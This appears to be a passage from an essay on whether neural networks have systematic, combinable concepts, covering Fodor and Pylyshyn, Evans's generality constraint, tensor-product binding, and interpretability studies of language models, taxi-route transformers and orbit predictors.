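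An older argument that thoughts have parts starts from the premise that people can think an unbounded number of thoughts. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland rejected this premise because people can hardly process "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the difficulty comes from limited memory. They argued that people easily follow "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also nests one clause in another, and would still follow it with more clauses about where the rat lived and who built the house. The argument from systematicity avoids this dispute because it needs only short sentences.

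Building sentences from parts also explains some inferences. "John went to the store and Mary went to the store" implies "Mary went to the store". The conclusion is a part of the premise, so a single rule (from "A and B", infer B) covers every pair of sentences. A network with one unit for each sentence would have to learn each of these inferences separately, from how often the units were active together. With 1,000 simple sentences, that would mean a million conjunctions. Some trained networks do better. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same neurons to add months and plain numbers.

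The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a related requirement in 1982, the *generality constraint*. In the version that *The generality of particular thought* discusses, someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, that b is F, and so on for other things and properties. For example, if you can think that the cat is hungry and that the neighbour is asleep, you can also think that the cat is asleep and that the neighbour is hungry. Twenty abilities, one for each of ten things and ten properties, are enough for 100 thoughts.

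The constraint applies only within "some reasonable range", because it is unclear whether anyone can think that Tuesday is hungry. Philosophers disagree about how wide the range must be, and *The generality of particular thought* rejects Evans's strong version for a weaker one. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe a fact about minds and explain it by positing symbols with parts. Evans instead sets a condition for having a thought at all. He regards a concept as an ability, so a network could meet his condition without containing anything that resembles a word.

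A researcher can use Evans's idea to test a probe. If she trains a probe for "hungry" on sentences about cats and dogs, it should also work on sentences about neighbours and vicars. If it doesn't, she has found something narrower than the concept of hunger.

Explained variance doesn't test for any of this, because it is measured only on the data supplied. Suppose some text often includes "the dog bites the man" but never "the man bites the dog". A model that cannot represent the second sentence will predict this text just as well as one that can.

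A defender of the statistical view can answer that larger bodies of text leave less room for such gaps. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, we can form 100 million sentences like "the dog bites the man". A model too small to store each sentence separately must reuse its representations of the 1,100 words to predict the sentences well. This is a good reason to expect some reuse, but actual text contains only a tiny and predictable fraction of the possible sentences, so we have to look at trained networks to find out how far the reuse goes.

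### Pet fish and explanations

A guppy is a typical pet fish, but it is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. This is a problem if we combine prototypes by averaging them. We can describe animals by their length in centimetres and their colourfulness from 0 to 10. A typical pet might be at (50, 3), a typical fish at (40, 2) and a guppy at (4, 9). Every weighted average of the typical pet and the typical fish has a length between 40 and 50 and a colourfulness between 2 and 3, so none is close to the guppy.

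We can infer that a guppy is a good example of a pet fish by thinking about how and why people keep fish. Pet fish live in tanks, so they have to be small, and people keep them mainly to look at, so bright colours are an advantage. Someone who had never seen a pet fish could work this out.

In 1985 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that people's theories about the world hold categories together. Shared properties can't do so alone, because any two things have endless properties in common. A plum and a lawnmower, for example, both weigh less than a tonne, and neither can hear. Murphy and Medin argued that people's theories determine which properties count. If a guest jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on, we may categorize him as drunk because that would explain what he did, even though people wouldn't list jumping into pools as a typical property of drunk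 people.

Defenders of prototypes can point out that we often learn what a combination is like by seeing examples, as with pet fish. But this doesn't explain how we understand combinations that are new to us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of chairs purchased on a Wednesday. There is no typical chair of this kind, yet anyone who knows the words understands the phrase. We could add to each prototype a core that takes part in combinations, but then the core would let us think about such chairs, and the prototype would only help us recognise a chair quickly.

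Someone who defines a concept as a model that explains variance has a better reply. A theory of how alcohol affects judgement is also a model, and it makes the guest's behaviour less surprising. If "model" includes theories, the definition can accommodate everything Murphy and Medin say. But a correct theory and an incorrect one that fits equally well get the same score, as with the staircase light and its two switches. The score depends only on an explanation's predictions, and people also use explanations to work out what would happen if something were different.

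The theory view doesn't explain combination either. "Fish that people keep in tanks to look at" is itself a combination of concepts, so a theory of pet fish presupposes the ability to combine concepts, which Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain.

### Who bites whom

The simplest way to combine directions in activation space is to add them, and for many purposes it works well. But a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Suppose the vector for "dog" is (1, 2), the vector for "bites" is (0, 4) and the vector for "man" is (3, 1). Then "dog bites man" has the vector

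(1, 2) + (0, 4) + (3, 1) = (4, 7),

and so does "man bites dog". Cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*, because the network has to bind each word to its position in the sentence. It isn't peculiar to language. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, mention 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and Lewis Carroll's observation that "I breathe when I sleep" differs from "I sleep when I breathe".

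One solution is to have a separate feature for each word in each role, such as "dog as biter" and "man as bitten". This distinguishes the two sentences, but Fodor and Pylyshyn show that it fails when a sentence has two clauses. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would have the features John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient, Bill-as-agent, hates and Sally-as-patient. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" would have the same features.

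More specific features, such as "John as the agent of a loving of Mary", would distinguish the sentences, but we would need about as many features as sentences. The psychologist George Miller estimated that the number of 20-word English sentences is of the same order as the number of seconds in the history of the universe.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a more efficient solution, the *tensor product*. Each word (the *filler*) has a vector, and so does each *role*. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in the first vector by every number in the second. We then add the results for all the words in the sentence. In our example, the role of biter is (1, 1) and the role of bitten is (1, −1). We leave out "bites" because it has the same role in both sentences.

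| Binding | Result |
|---|---|
| Dog as biter | (1, 1, 2, 2) |
| Man as bitten | (3, −3, 1, −1) |
| Sum for "dog bites man" | (4, −2, 3, 1) |
| Man as biter | (3, 3, 1, 1) |
| Dog as bitten | (1, −1, 2, −2) |
| Sum for "man bites dog" | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The two sums differ, and we can recover who did what. To find the biter, we take the dot product of the first pair of numbers with the role vector (1, 1) and divide by 2, the role vector's squared length, then do the same with the second pair. For "dog bites man", this gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which form (1, 2), the vector for "dog". To find who was bitten, we use the role vector (1, −1) instead, which gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, or (3, 1), the vector for "man".

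This scheme provides the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. A network that has a vector for "vicar" can represent a vicar who bites and a vicar whom someone bites, without learning either separately. Agent and patient roles alone are not enough for the example with two clauses, so we need roles such as "agent of the first clause". We can build these by binding one role to another, which keeps the number of basic vectors small.

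Whether this rescues connectionism is a separate question. *Systematicity redux* presents Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge as a dilemma. If connectionists can't explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate. If they explain it by building a language of thought out of units and connections, they haven't offered an alternative to the language of thought. By the time of *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), researchers had proposed many models in response, including Smolensky's, and philosophers were still arguing about whether any succeeded. We don't need to settle that to say what a concept is, because on both sides of the dilemma a concept is something that can fill different roles.

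### Roles in trained networks

Smolensky designed tensor products by hand, and nobody builds them into language models. McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks learn something equivalent. They assume that a network's vector for an input has the form

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ is the tensor product of a filler and its role, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the sum. They choose a set of roles, such as "subject" and "object", and find the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b that best reproduce the network's own vectors. Then they put the formula's output in place of those vectors and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

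They began with small networks trained on lists of letters. For networks that reverse a list, roles that give each letter's position from both ends reproduced the behaviour with at least 99.98 per cent accuracy in all ten runs. The method did very badly when every letter had the same role, which amounts to plain addition. Plain addition worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, as expected, because the original order doesn't affect the sorted list.

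They next studied seven language models with published weights, focusing on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b. It performed six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. The logic problems were syllogisms, such as inferring "No gamblers are polite agents" from "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters". In every layer, the researchers replaced the model's vector for each token that varied between problems with the output of their formula. Average accuracy on each task fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

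They also edited single parts of the structure. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the vector for "polite" describing the subject. The model then usually behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In −2 + 3 × −4, they replaced the 3 with an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer about 90 per cent of the time.

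Editing the activations at a word was nearly enough to change that word, but changing its role also required edits at many other words. The model's record of who did what to whom is therefore spread over the sentence, and a researcher who looks for a concept at a single token may identify the concept but miss its role.

These results could also arise if the model had an unrelated vector for each pair, such as "polite-describing-the-subject", and the formula had memorised them. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs while fitting the formula and then tested it on inputs containing them. Without a systematic relation between fillers and roles, the formula would arrange the withheld pairs correctly only by chance, which is one time in six when there are three of them. It did much better than chance for almost all the networks, with the exception of arithmetic in GPT-OSS.

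This is strong evidence against the fifth step of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, at least for these tasks. The activations have parts, in the sense that we can remove one, put it in another role and predict the result. But the researchers supplied the roles, and the sentences followed fixed templates. The method also doesn't show how the network produces vectors of this form.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers withheld the pairs from their formula but not from the network. Other studies have withheld combinations from networks, often with poor results. In one from 2020, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it appeared as the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may arrange its vectors systematically only for the combinations in its training data. In some older word embeddings, for example, "king" minus "man"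 plus "woman" is close to "queen". Those vectors are entries in a lookup table, so if "queen" had never occurred in the training text, nothing would have moved its vector to the right place. A network like this would have systematic representations but lack the ability to handle new combinations, which systematicity was supposed to explain.

### A map of Manhattan

Concepts also have to fit together over a long series of steps, and a model can be good at single steps without achieving this. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example, a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

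They therefore proposed two tests of longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, the model should allow at least one continuation after one sequence but rule it out after the other.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "southwest". The models chose legal next turns nearly 100 per cent of the time and could often find the shortest route. But the models did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a model's routes, it included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The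 models' performance also broke down when the researchers forced them to take detours. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion after examining the internal representations of the model trained on random walks. They found a direction for each intersection. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy on new routes. To test whether the model also represented the streets, they added the direction for one intersection, gave the model a turn, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93 per cent. When they changed the taxi's represented position to an intersection beside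 its destination, the model could make the turn that led to the destination.

On their account, the model has a good map but sometimes misidentifies its location on it. It fits more than 4,500 directions into a small part of its activation space, so they overlap. The average angle between an intersection's direction and the nearest other one is 48°. At that angle, a reading of 1 along the correct direction comes with about 0.67 along its nearest neighbour, so when the signal is weak, a little noise can make the reading for the wrong intersection higher.

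The signal is weakest when the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination. This almost never happened in training, where routes began about nine moves from their destination, but it was common in the tests. With forced detours, the model made an illegal move on 26 per cent of rides.

Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by intervening. In one common type of failure, removing the noise eliminated 80 per cent of the probability the model gave to illegal moves, and strengthening the signal eliminated 56 per cent. They also examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. For 94 of these pairs, the model did not allow the same continuations after both routes, but its activations indicated the correct intersection in every case.

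Fodor and Pylyshyn defended human thought similarly. They blamed people's trouble with nested clauses on limited memory rather than on a lack of the relevant rules, noting that people do better with a pencil and paper. If that defence is acceptable for people, it should be acceptable for networks too, provided someone shows what the limitation is and that performance improves without it. The interventions on the taxi model supply this evidence.

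However, the taxi model tends to represent intersections that allow the same turns with similar directions, so when it mistakes one intersection for another, its next turn is often still legal. This suits next-turn prediction and resembles the Othello model, which confused boards that had the same legal moves. The taxi model's concepts are good enough to locate it in Manhattan, but what it was trained to predict has influenced which places it represents as similar.

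An accurate map was also not enough for the model to find its way. The model separately represents the direction of its destination, like a compass. When the researchers removed this representation, the model still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

### Orbits and pictures

A follow-up study by Vafa, Chang and colleagues in 2025 concerned a concept that explains the data instead of describing them. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it became very good at predicting where a planet would go next. Isaac Newton explained such orbits by a force,

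F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the model a little further to output this force. If it had already been using something like Newton's law, it should have learned to do so easily and correctly. But the formula that best fitted its outputs was not Newton's, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

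The experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction on one kind of data doesn't require the concept that explains those data. Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets without the law of gravitation, knowing only that each planet moves in an ellipse and how its speed varies. A model trained only on orbits can also predict them without a concept of force. Newton's concept is valuable because it combines with others, so that the same law applies to planets, tides and falling apples. The experiment is weaker evidence about what a network would learn if it also had to predict tides and falling apples.

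Networks with the same output can also differ greatly inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that each draw a single picture by computing a colour for every point. Some had evolved on a website where visitors repeatedly chose pictures they liked and the program varied the networks behind them. The researchers then used ordinary training to make other networks draw nearly identical pictures. Changing one weight in the evolved network for a skull could open the skull's mouth, while similar changes in the trained network tended to distort the picture without regard to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's kind of representation "fractured" and "entangled", and worry that large models have it too.

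Both networks reproduce the picture, so explained variance can't distinguish them. Only the evolved one has anything like a concept of a mouth, because it's the only one in which we can alter the mouth without changing the rest of the picture. But being able to open the mouth doesn't help a network draw one fixed picture. Representing mouths separately is more useful for a model that has to handle thousands of faces, some with open mouths and some with closed ones.

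### Larger models

The taxi, orbit and drawing networks are all small or narrowly trained, so we can't generalise from them to every network. Larger models do better on some related tests. Vafa and colleagues cite research in which larger language models connected words such as "north" with positions on a grid and then handled new layouts. GPT-OSS was over 90 per cent accurate on five of McCoy and colleagues' six tasks, but only 76 per cent accurate on syllogisms. High accuracy on a few templates doesn't establish that a model can combine any concept it has with any other, though, and neither Evans nor Fodor and Pylyshyn would accept this as enough.

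The most capable commercial models are harder to assess. McCoy and colleagues could study only models with published weights, because their method requires access to the activations. With other models, outsiders are mostly limited to asking questions and judging the answers. Correctly handling a sentence about a vicar who bites a lawnmower is some evidence that a model combines concepts systematically, but if its training text is secret, it is hard to be sure the combination is new to it. Wrong answers are ambiguous too. The taxi model's illegal turns looked like proof that it had no map until Beckmann and colleagues examined its activations.
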